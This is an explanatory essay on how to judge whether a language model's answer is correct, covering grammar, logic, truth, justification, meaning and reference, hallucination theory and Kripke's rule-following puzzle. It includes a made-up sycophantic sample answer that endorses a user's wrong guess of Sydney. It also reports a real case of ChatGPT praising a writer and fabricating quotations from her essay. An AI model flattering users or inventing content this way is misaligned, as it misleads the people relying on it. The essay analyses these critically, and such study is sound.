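# Judging whether a language model's answer is correct: grammar, logic, truth, justification and human feedback

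## What a language model produces and what "correct" can mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, working out what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on very large language models. People ask them questions and call the answers right or wrong. Philosophers, linguists and engineers disagree about what these judgements apply to and which standards justify them. *Output* is a neutral word for what is being judged. It means the text a model produces in reply to a prompt, considered apart from whoever or whatever produced it.

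A language model is a function that takes a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary (Schlangen, *LLMs as Function Approximators*, 2024). After the word "Taylor", for instance, the old model GPT-2 gave "Swift" a probability of 43%, "is" 2.1% and "Hall" 1.9% (*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, 2023). Separate software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the text stops. The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers adjust the model's numerical weights over billions or trillions of examples. The result is a *base model*, which continues text and may well continue a question with more questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers then train it further on examples of the task at hand,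 on people's judgements of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) and on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code. Schlangen argues that after such training it makes sense to treat the output as a response rather than just a continuation. Many recent models also produce reasoning before the answer, generating it token by token in the same way.

### Why likely text can be wrong

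Nothing in this procedure checks the text against the world. A chatbot with web search can fetch a page, but the page then becomes more text to continue. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 12%. Sampling will then produce "Sydney" about one time in eight. Developers can remove this randomness by making the software always take the most probable token, but if "Sydney" were the most probable, the software would produce the false answer every time.

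It is tempting to blame the training text, which is full of mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that clean text would not cure the problem. They divide plausible strings into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Then they turn the model into a classifier, which counts a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. They test the classifier on a half-and-half mix of genuine training text and errors picked at random, and write $\mathrm{err}_{iiv}$ ("is it valid") for the share it gets wrong. The rate $\mathrm{err}$ at which the model generates errors then obeys

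$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the strings above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pre-training keeps $\delta$ small.

For example, each person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. If the birthday never appeared in the training text, the classifier has no pattern to infer it from and can do little better than guess at random, so $\mathrm{err}_{iiv}$ approaches one half and $\mathrm{err}$ approaches one. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model that only outputs "I don't know" escapes the bound, as does one that recites its training text, but neither is a good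 language model.

The birthday argument does not explain why a model would name Sydney as Australia's capital, because the fact that it is Canberra must appear many times in training text. Frequency may explain the error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists, among the sources of such errors, a bias towards statements that the training text attests and another towards what is relatively frequent in it, and Sydney is presumably written about more than Canberra. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in. Its reasoning includes the words "Sydney, which is the capital", and it concludes that the building is in Petersham. A leading model in 2026 would be unlikely to make this mistake, but the general point still holds.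 *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that these models are imperfect tools because they model only language.

### Four things to judge

Kalai and colleagues need only two categories for their theorem about error rates. Their error category includes "Greatings. How kan eye help?", a miscount of the letters in "CAT" and a false birthday. Someone who has to tell a user what is wrong with an answer needs finer distinctions. Five made-up answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" are enough to show them.

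- (A) "Canberra is the capital of Australia."
- (B) "Canberra are the capital of Australia."
- (C) "Sydney, because a country's capital is always its largest city and Sydney is Australia's largest."
- (D) "Canberra, because it is Australia's largest city."
- (E) "Great question! It's Sydney, as you thought."

Answer E goes to a user who has already suggested Sydney.

A judge may look at the *string*, which is just the sequence of characters. A simple program can search it for "Canberra". A, B and D pass that check and C and E fail, which happens to match the truth, but "Anywhere but Canberra" would also pass.

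*Propositions, sentences and statements* (Engel, 1998) defines a *sentence* as a string of words formed according to the syntactic rules of a language. B breaks one of those rules because its singular subject has a plural verb, but any reader will understand what it means.

A sentence communicates a *proposition*, which is what the sentence says on an occasion of use and can be true or false. A German who writes "Canberra ist die Hauptstadt Australiens" expresses the same proposition as A with a different sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* accordingly treats a sentence as true because the proposition it expresses is true. A sentence's truth can also depend on when it is used. Section 125 of the Australian Constitution, which the Parliamentary Education Office reproduces, had Parliament sit at Melbourne until it could meet at a new seat of government,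 so "Parliament sits in Melbourne" was true in 1902 and is false now. "Canberra" alone is not a full sentence, but the question supplies the rest. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a question expresses a set of propositions, each of them a complete answer, and the one-word reply picks one of them. Whether a machine's output expresses any proposition is disputed.

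The act of answering can also be judged. Someone who tests a microphone in a windowless room by saying "It's raining", when it happens to be raining outside, has said something true without asserting it. The encyclopedia uses this example to distinguish a true proposition from an *assertion*, the act of putting a proposition forward as true, for which the speaker can be held to account. The philosopher J. L. Austin further distinguished acts of saying, acts like asserting, and acts like persuading. Reiland, in *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts*, calls this distinction the central pillar of Austin's theory. A human friend who gave reply E would have said that Sydney is the capital, asserted it, and pleased the listener, and each of these acts can be judged separately. When a model gives the reply, it is doubtful whether it asserts anything. Schlangen asks when, or how,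 generated text would acquire the force of an assertion, and rejects the idea that a high enough rate of accurate answers settles the question.

### Regularities, norms and two senses of "correct"

A language model learns from what people have written, which is a record of what they do. A *norm* is a rule about what people ought to do. If most people wrote "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, that would be a regularity, but it would not give anyone a reason to write "Sydney".

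The difference between following a rule and copying a habit is hard to detect from behaviour alone. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer model into a debate with two other AI agents, which shared their reasoning only with participants who kept an unstated and silly rule, such as writing "brimble" for "because". The researchers then gave individual agents quirks that nobody enforced, such as a pet symbol or the made-up word "velmish". The newcomer copied the quirks along with the rule, and the setups that followed the rule best also copied the most. When the researchers capped replies at 200 words and made the quirks burdensome (one was to open with a sonnet), the newcomer did not become more selective, and in nearly all setups both its accuracy and its rule-following fell steeply. The rules were arbitrary by design, so the result is weak evidence about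 norms that a model has met millions of times in training, such as subject–verb agreement.

Further training does shift models away from mere regularity. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) took 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a further-trained counterpart, and had them predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. The base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The further-trained models won by about four to one on one-shot games and about two to one on simple lotteries. Shapira and colleagues infer that the extra training tilts a model towards behaviour that people endorse, which fits simple choices well but fits long games of bluff and retaliation badly. If they are right, the model has moved towards a norm of sorts, but one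 that concerns approved conduct rather than factual matters such as the location of a capital.

Philosophers disagree about whether calling an answer "correct" implies that someone ought to give it. Saul Kripke argued that meaning addition by "+" has a normative link to answering "68 + 57" with 125, in that a person who means addition *should* give that answer, whatever they *will* do. Boghossian, in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, accepts that 125 is the correct answer but denies that anything follows, without further assumptions, about what the person ought to say. For example, someone who wants to mislead an audience ought, given that aim, to say something incorrect. Boghossian still counts correctness as normative in a weaker, evaluative sense, because it appeals to a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) reports that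 other critics go further and hold that semantic correctness only sorts uses of a word into kinds, such as the true and the false. On their view, calling a red thing "green" is false but breaks no rule of meaning. Their opponents reply that a notion of correctness without an "ought" or "may" is not a notion of correctness at all.

A judge of outputs can leave that quarrel open by separating two questions. The first is whether the output meets a *standard of correctness*, a rule or fact that makes it right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of it. (Arai and Tsugawa (2024) would dispute "regardless of what anyone thinks of it", since *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* proposes a consensus theory of truth for language models that rests partly on human feedback.) The second is what the model should have produced. For example, a teacher writing a quiz may ask for a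 tempting wrong answer to the Australia question. The model should then produce "Sydney", even though Sydney is not the capital.

### The five answers marked

| Answer | Grammar | Validity | Truth | Justification | Likely user approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes | No argument | True | None offered | High, less so from a user who expected Sydney |
| B | Fails | No argument | True | None offered | Middling |
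| C | Passes | Valid | False | Fails: rests on a false rule | High from users who do not know the answer |
| D | Passes | Invalid as it stands | True | Fails: the reason is false | Fairly high, since the city is right |
| E | Passes | No argument | False | None beyond the user's own guess | High from the user who suggested Sydney |

The entries in the approval column are guesses, but they have some basis. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that confidence and fluency correlate with reward in training, and that models can learn to maximise them at the expense of accuracy. C and E are both very confident and fluent.

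C is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Since the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false. The rule about largest cities is false, because Canberra, Washington and Ottawa are all exceptions to it. Whether the other premise is true depends on how a city is defined, so even a plain factual premise can need a definition before anyone can mark it. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Regional population* (2026) gives Greater Sydney 5,638,830 people in June 2025 and Greater Melbourne 5,435,590. Capuano's *The top 50 largest cities and towns in Australia (2026 update)* compares the cities by built-up area and puts Melbourne ahead by 108,600 people, mainly because that measure leaves the Central Coast out of Sydney.

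D names the right city but gives a bad reason. Its premise about Canberra is false, since the city has 484,630 people, less than a tenth of Sydney's population. The argument is also invalid unless one adds C's false rule. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) includes a similar example from a real model. A small model answered correctly in a single sentence. The version trained by the paper's method also named Canberra, but falsely added that it is Australia's largest city, has over 3 million people and lies on the northern coast. A grader who checked only the city's name would pass both answers.

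A is true because of law and history, not size. Section 125 required the seat of government to be in New South Wales and at least a hundred miles from Sydney. Founding Docs' *Commonwealth of Australia Constitution Act 1900 (UK)* recounts how Sydney interests then pushed for a site close to the hundred-mile limit and Victorians for one far beyond it, until the Seat of Government Act 1908 specified the place.

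The checks depend on one another, which suggests an order. A judge first settles whether the output means anything, since only then can truth and validity apply, and then asks whether the model itself, as distinct from its text, can be correct. Grammar comes next, because a badly garbled sentence may leave no definite proposition to check. Logic comes before the facts, because the judge has to work out which facts an answer relies on (in C, the rule about largest cities) before looking them up. Justification comes after the facts, because a false reason, like D's, gives no good support. Law, professional standards and ethics follow, since a true and well-supported answer can still fail to meet them. Human feedback comes last, because a judge can find out what approval measures only by comparing it with the other verdicts.

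## Deciding whether the output says anything that can be true or false

Anyone who marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true assumes that the output expresses a proposition. Some philosophers deny that it does. If an ant happened to crawl through sand in the shape of those words, nobody would learn anything about Australia from its trail. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) liken a chatbot's answer to the ant's trail, however useful the answer may be. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. If both premises hold, the outputs are meaningless, and so neither true nor false.

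### Whether meaning needs intentions

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for sports equipment, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that what she said depends on which she had in mind. In their strongest example, Sita sees a shape and mistakes it for the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her listeners naturally assume she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If her listeners' reasonable interpretation determined the meaning, she would have said something true.

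Pronouns raise the same problem. Most readers of "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" will picture Maya in her own glasses. But if Sita can see that far only with her red glasses on, it is more natural to picture Sita wearing them, and with other background stories either woman could be wearing the other's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intentions can determine which reading is correct, so if a model without intentions outputs the two sentences, there is no fact about who wore whose glasses.

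Many sentences look unambiguous, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument. Marks on a page mean nothing by themselves, and the same marks could belong to any number of possible languages. In Canada, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, but in Britain it may be about the back of a car. A speaker has to adopt one set of conventions, and on this view no convention applies without her intentions. She still can't mean whatever she likes. If Sita is talking to Canadians in Toronto, she cannot mean the back of a car, because they have no way of recognising that meaning. The argument applies even to answer A, because "Canberra" is the name of a city, a British jet bomber and an ocean liner.

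Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask much less of ordinary speakers than the philosopher Paul Grice, who built layered intentions into meaning, such as intending the listener to recognise what the speaker intends. For them it is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and that the animal concept led her to say "bat". Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, objects that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates perfectly well without Grice's layered intentions. The objection works against Grice, but a toddler can plausibly manage the equivalent of what Sita does. Leighton's other example is harder for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Somebody absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" with no wish to communicate, and a passer-by reads the note and acts on it. A sceptic would have to say that the scribbler's knowledge of English was somehow at work, which is much less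 than an intention to tell anyone anything.

### Whether models lack intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend their second premise by describing how models work. A model's tokens often do not match words or meaningful parts of words. The model first turns each token's fixed number into a vector, a list of numbers it can calculate with. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can also process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as language. Since developers train models to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs a model has would be about which tokens tend to occur together. By contrast, when somebody asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she understands the names, remembers where the F train goes and chooses words to express what she remembers.

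The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that a transformer, the kind of network behind current models, then replaces each word's fixed vector with one that depends on the surrounding words, so "bat" gets a different vector near "cave" than near "wicket". Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite strong evidence that models distinguish fine-grained senses of a word in this way. A model's internal state may well determine, then, which of the two words it is producing.

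That still leaves the question of what connects either word to bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English*, with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its speakers had produced text with the same statistics as ours, a model trained on it would have the same weights and give the same outputs. So nothing inside the model makes its words about bats rather than something else. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the model's output is meaningless. A photocopier would also make the same copy of a page whether the author wrote in English or English*, and they accept that photocopies are meaningful. The copy gets its meaning from the original, which is outside the machine. The disagreement is over whether a model's new sentences can get their meaning from outside too.

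Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the second premise. They hold that systems like ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, and they object to starting from low-level details of the computation. According to Stone and Stojnić, Cappelen and Dever rely heavily on how well people make sense of chatbots by attributing such states to them, which leaves unexplained what a chatbot's communicative intention would be. Training with human feedback rewards particular texts, whatever proposition they convey, and it tracks the average preferences of paid raters, not what the present user believes. These points give reason to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, but they don't prove that no intention could arise from such training. The quickest way to defend the view that the output has meaning is to drop the requirement that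 intentions lie behind it.

### Meaning by convention

Stone and Stojnić take this approach. They grant that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but deny that meaning requires them, even in people. Their main evidence is slips of the tongue. For example, someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might say "Rats belong to the family felidae." The sentence is false, not meaningless, and the speaker would lose points for it in a trivia contest, even though they never intended to use the word "rats".

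Stone and Stojnić use psychologists' models of speech production to explain what makes it the word "rats", if no intention does. A concept activates an entry in the speaker's mental dictionary, the activation spreads to related entries, and the most active entry determines what the speaker says. In a slip, a related entry becomes the most active. Each entry belongs to a public word because of a chain of use that goes back to whoever coined it. The tennis "racket" descends, through the names of games in French and Latin, from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the noisy "racket" began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. Training gives a model something similar by pushing the vectors for "racket" in one direction when "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and in another when "din" and "banging" are. Unlike the wind and the ant, the model selects one of these learned items when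 it outputs "racket".

This account explains the bat in the window as well as the sceptics' account does. Sita selected the entry for the animal, so she said something false, whatever her listeners thought. The case shows that something about Sita matters, but not that it is an intention.

Slips are weak evidence about machines, however. The person who says "rats" is trying to speak English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that this general intention gives the word its meaning even when the speaker chooses the wrong word. Another of Stone and Stojnić's examples has the same weakness. A doctor means to text "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to their child but sends it to a nurse. The nurse who carries out a test at four can fairly claim to have followed instructions, but the doctor did intend to write English to somebody. Human speakers always have some intentions, so no human slip can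 show that words would keep their meaning without any intentions.

A chess program is a better test. It does not intend to follow the rules of chess, yet its outputs are moves, and a player who loses to it has really lost. Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots likewise conform to the conventions of language without taking part in them as people do. A sceptic may answer that the chess program's outputs count as moves because programmers wrote the rules into it and meant it to play. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give a reason to doubt that creators' intentions matter so much. If one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd for only the second team's model to produce meaningful text.

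The chess program makes it plausible that an output can be a sentence of English without an intention behind it. The analogy doesn't explain how words in the output refer to things, because a knight on a chessboard doesn't have to stand for any actual knight. "Canberra" has to stand for the city if the answer is to be true, and that link has to come from the history of the word.

Stone and Stojnić also deny that a speaker's intentions determine what a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" means Phil if Liz acted in response to the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence compares what Phil and Liz each did. They hold that rules of language determine who the pronoun refers to on each reading, and cite an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear a mistake, as though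 the speaker had called Reagan "her". If listeners just worked out what the speaker must have intended, they would settle on Thatcher without trouble.

On this approach, "she" would refer to Sita if the second sentence explains how Sita managed to see so far, and to Maya if it describes what Sita saw. But Stone and Stojnić do not explain what determines the right link between the sentences when a chatbot produces them. Grindrod, who also thinks that outputs are meaningful, admits that pronouns and ambiguous words need much more work. He mentions a proposal by the philosopher Eliot Michaelson that later text can settle what an earlier word referred to. If the model goes on to write "Without them she would have seen only a blur", the wearer is Sita. If it stops after mentioning the glasses, a judge should mark the sentence as ambiguous. The sentence is still meaningful, since on every reading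 Sita saw Maya and somebody was wearing red glasses.

### Reference borrowed from other speakers

The idea that a word's history connects it to the world comes from *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain it with a student called Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His only real belief about Peano fits Gödel better, and he could not tell the two apart, but his word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it traces back to the man. Similarly, people who cannot tell elms from beeches can still refer to beeches by relying on people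 who can tell them apart.

A model trained on the sentence that Luke read receives a string of characters with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen infer that a model's lack of experience does not prevent its words from referring. In their view, reference depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the word, and they leave that open. To belong, the model may have to intend, in some minimal way, to use words as the community does. They warn against demanding more of models here than of young children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

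Hattiangadi and Schoubye focus on this minimal intention. Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, so does not refer to the emperor. Stone and Stojnić reply that the aardvark's name is a new word with the same spelling, which is why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" cannot be about the emperor in its first half and the aardvark in its second. If they are right, the aardvark example gives no reason to require an intention every time somebody repeats an old name.

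Grindrod also tries to account for meaning without the intention. He thinks most philosophers are wrong to test models against theories of how *thoughts* get their content, because a new speaker joins a language whose words already have meanings, while a new thought may have to get its content from scratch. He adapts an account by Gareth Evans, who divided the users of a name into producers and consumers. Producers deal with the thing itself and can add information about it, while consumers rely on the information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". For Grindrod, language models are consumers of every name they use. When they use the name "Canberra", for example, they depend entirely on people who have been there or met someone who has. Evans required users to intend to join in the practice of using a name, so Grindrod has to drop that requirement.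 He finds further support in Ruth Millikan's view that a word gets its meaning from its lineage, in which people keep reproducing the word because it does something useful for speakers and listeners. He claims only that outputs are meaningful on some plausible theories, and a sceptic can prefer another theory.

In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever proposed a different revision, in which a name in a system's output can refer to the main causal source of the information that the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, then the name refers to the boxer even when the model is telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score. This is a fair objection to any theory that gives each spelling one source, but it is much weaker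 if the surrounding text determines which Muhammad is meant, as it does for the two kinds of racket.

Even if a model's words do refer to things, *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that reference looks too thin if it is only a link from an output through the training data to some object. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) discusses Izzy, a character whom Mandelkern and Linzen imagine growing up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. Izzy's words can refer to apples, but he cannot look at an apple and find out that he was wrong. A judge should likewise distinguish reference from reliability. If "Sydney" refers to Sydney, that is enough to make answer E false, but it is no reason to trust the next answer.

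### Names that nobody has used before

Text can keep its meaning when it is copied without anyone's supervision. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a page about Shakespeare falling out of its binding into a faulty copier, and the accidental copies are still about Shakespeare. They then extend the idea to new sentences. A simple program that swaps names in existing text might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the original's structure. A program that picks words at random might happen to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but they judge that string meaningless because only chance put its words together.

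They group language models with the name-swapper. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. Grammar alone would not make the output intelligible, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but nonsense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use English* to object that models respond to the statistics of text, not to its intelligibility. But a process can preserve meaning by responding to something else that accompanies it, as the photocopier does.

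Copying cannot explain every case, because a model can also invent a name. Lederman and Mahowald told GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and give true facts under it. It described a "Marion Starlight" who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, and presumably no one had ever called him Marion Starlight. The user's intentions might explain why the name refers to him, but Lederman and Mahowald think it would still do so if a random process had happened to generate the same prompt. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, a system has intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. On that view, the case is evidence that the model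 has intentions.

Stone and Stojnić imagine a human friend who plays the same game and has Paul Barras in mind but gets the history wrong. They say the text is still about Robespierre, so the friend's intention does not matter. This example is less convincing than their slips of the tongue, since one could just as well say that the friend has told falsehoods about Barras, just as Luke referred to Peano even though his description fitted Gödel. But "Marion Starlight", unlike "Peano", had no history of use to fix its reference, so perhaps its reference depends more on the description.

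The marking depends on whom "Marion Starlight" refers to. The pamphlet sounds more like the one Sieyès wrote in defence of the third estate, and Sieyès survived the Revolution. If "Marion Starlight" is Robespierre, a judge can question the detail about the pamphlet. If the name refers to whoever fits the whole description, it may refer to nobody. The practical course is to ask the model whom it meant and mark the facts against that name, though its reply is another output and may not match whatever produced the first.

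### What a sceptic can still call correct

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why chatbot outputs are useful by what they call *ersatz meaning*, and they do not tell people to stop using chatbots. When Sita comes across an ant's trail in the shape of an English sentence, she reads it automatically, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Users do the same with a chatbot. Asked whether any mammals can fly, it might output "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about what "bat" means here. The reader assumes it means the animal, because a piece of sports equipment would be irrelevant to the question and would make the sentence obviously false. The reader ends up with a true belief and perhaps with knowledge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on chatbot output in this way themselves. To show that "Malik is quite tall"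 can be true of a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall, they cite ChatGPT for the average height at that age, 102 to 109 cm. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises Cowley's 2025 work, which similarly holds that people, not the model, add the meaning.

A sceptic can therefore keep the truth column in the table of five answers and say that it applies to the reader's interpretation. The choice of interpretation needs limits, or a user could make answer E true by reading "Sydney" as a name for Canberra. Hattiangadi and Schoubye advise choosing the interpretation with the greatest expected benefit to one's knowledge. This is sensible for someone who wants to learn from a chatbot, but it is a poor rule for grading one, because it tends to give ambiguous output the benefit of the doubt and so raise its score. A grader should use the reading that the intended users would most probably adopt, even if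 that reading makes the answer false.

Stone and Stojnić think that critics of chatbot output cannot also be sceptics about whether it has meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised her work and quoted lines about Madonna and Instagram that she had not written. It had not retrieved the essay they were supposed to come from. Anyone who calls these quotations fabricated takes the output to mean that the lines are in the essay. A sceptic can say instead that the output leads readers to believe, falsely, that the essay contains them. Stone and Stojnić find such rewording cumbersome and fear that, if pushed far enough, it would leave human speech too with no meaning except what listeners give it. The first objection is about style, and the second assumes that a sceptic cannot distinguish people from chatbots,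 although sceptics do so by appealing to intentions. But Stone and Stojnić are right that a critic needs some proposition to compare with the essay, because an output with no content, not even content supplied by a reader, could not be a fabrication.

The choice of theory makes very little difference for a clear sentence. Both sides accept that "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true and that Guinzburg's quotations were bogus. The choice matters more when a sentence is ambiguous. If two graders disagree about who wore the red glasses, the sceptic holds that neither has misread the output, because it had no meaning to misread. On the convention view, one of them may have misread it. The theories also differ when one program passes text to another and no person reads it. Stone and Stojnić can call that text true or false, whereas the sceptic can only say how a reader would have interpreted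 it. If outputs are meaningless, they are not testimony, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, so a user who believes one cannot claim that the chatbot told them so. The user needs some other reason to rely on it, such as the chatbot's record on similar questions.

A judge can still mark such answers by first writing down the proposition, along with whatever in the question or the surrounding text supports that reading. If a parent asks how Malik compares with his classmates, "Malik is quite tall" means "Malik is tall for a boy of five", which is true at 130 cm. If the parent asks whether he could reach a shelf made for adults, the same sentence means that he is tall compared with people in general, which is false.

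## Deciding whether the model itself can be right or wrong

A machine that prints "4" whatever anyone types would give the right answer to 2 + 2 and a wrong answer to 1 + 2. In *Can a machine with no understanding be right*, Milan uses this machine, and a program that picks a random number from 1 to 10, to question whether ChatGPT is ever correct or only happens to print correct information. Milan suggests that people stop saying AI gets things correct or makes mistakes.

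If a machine prints "4" in response to every question, its answer is still correct when the question is 2 + 2, and a pupil who copies it down has the correct answer in her exercise book. But the machine deserves no credit, because it would have printed "4" whatever the question was. A program that answers at random deserves none either, since the question has no effect on its answer. A pocket calculator's output depends on the question in a way that makes it right nearly every time, so people can rely on it. Language models are more like the calculator, because their answers change with the question and, on many subjects, are mostly right.

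Someone who says that a model "got it right" may mean only that it is reliable, which anyone can check against a record of its answers. They may also mean that the model followed the rule that makes the answer correct, or that it stood behind the answer as a speaker does and a calculator does not. A good record isn't enough to support either of the last two claims, and philosophers disagree about what else would.

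### Plus and quus

The best-known puzzle about following a rule comes from Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Ada has only ever added numbers below 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "+" she has always meant a function called *quus*, written ⊕:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

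Every answer Ada has ever given fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes this arithmetical correctness from *meta-linguistic* correctness, which depends on the function Ada means by "+". The sceptic suggests that she means quus. Kripke calls this suggestion wild, but if it is false, some fact about Ada must make it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic allows her a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her mind and behaviour. If she still cannot find the fact that makes "+" mean plus, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one.

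Ada could reply that she learned a general method, not a list of sums. For example, she adds two heaps of marbles by pushing them together and counting all the marbles. But she has only ever counted fairly small heaps, so the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant something that agrees with counting for those heaps and gives 5 for bigger ones. The sceptic can reinterpret any instruction she cites to explain "count" in the same way.

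The *dispositional* reply appeals to what Ada would have said, as well as what she did say. She would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her last year, and she would give the sum for countless other pairs of numbers. Perhaps meaning plus just is being disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke objects that some numbers are too long for Ada to have any disposition to add them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those. Meaning plus is supposed to settle the answer for every pair of numbers, and Boghossian, in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, calls this its infinitary character. Kripke's distinction between what Ada *would* say and what she *should* say also counts against this reply. If she tends to forget to carry, she is disposed to give wrong answers, and a simple dispositional account cannot explain why they are wrong.

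These objections apply to language models. A model's probabilities describe its dispositions exactly, since they determine how likely it is to produce any answer to any prompt it can take in. If Kripke is right, someone with the complete list of probabilities still could not tell from it which answers followed the model's rule and which broke it.

Kripke's reply, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, appeals to Ada's community instead of a fact about Ada alone. Other people may say that she means plus when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. If she began to answer 5, they would correct her, and if she persisted, they would no longer be entitled to say that she means plus. A community has also done only finitely many sums, so this reply doesn't supply the fact that the sceptic asked for, and Kripke doesn't claim that it does.

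The puzzle applies to people as much as to machines. If the sceptic is right, no inner fact makes a person's "plus" mean plus either. On the communal reply, a model whose sums agreed with ours often enough might even seem to mean plus by "plus".

### Testing whether models follow rules

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, use the puzzle to criticize the usual tests of language models. A model's training text is a finite history of use, like Ada's past sums. A test set is another finite batch of cases, even if its questions are harder or less familiar, so a high score does not establish that the model has acquired the rule for all other cases. They propose testing *abstraction* and *recursion*, two abilities that let people go beyond the examples they have met. Abstraction replaces particular quantities with variables,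 and recursion here means applying a procedure repeatedly to its own results.

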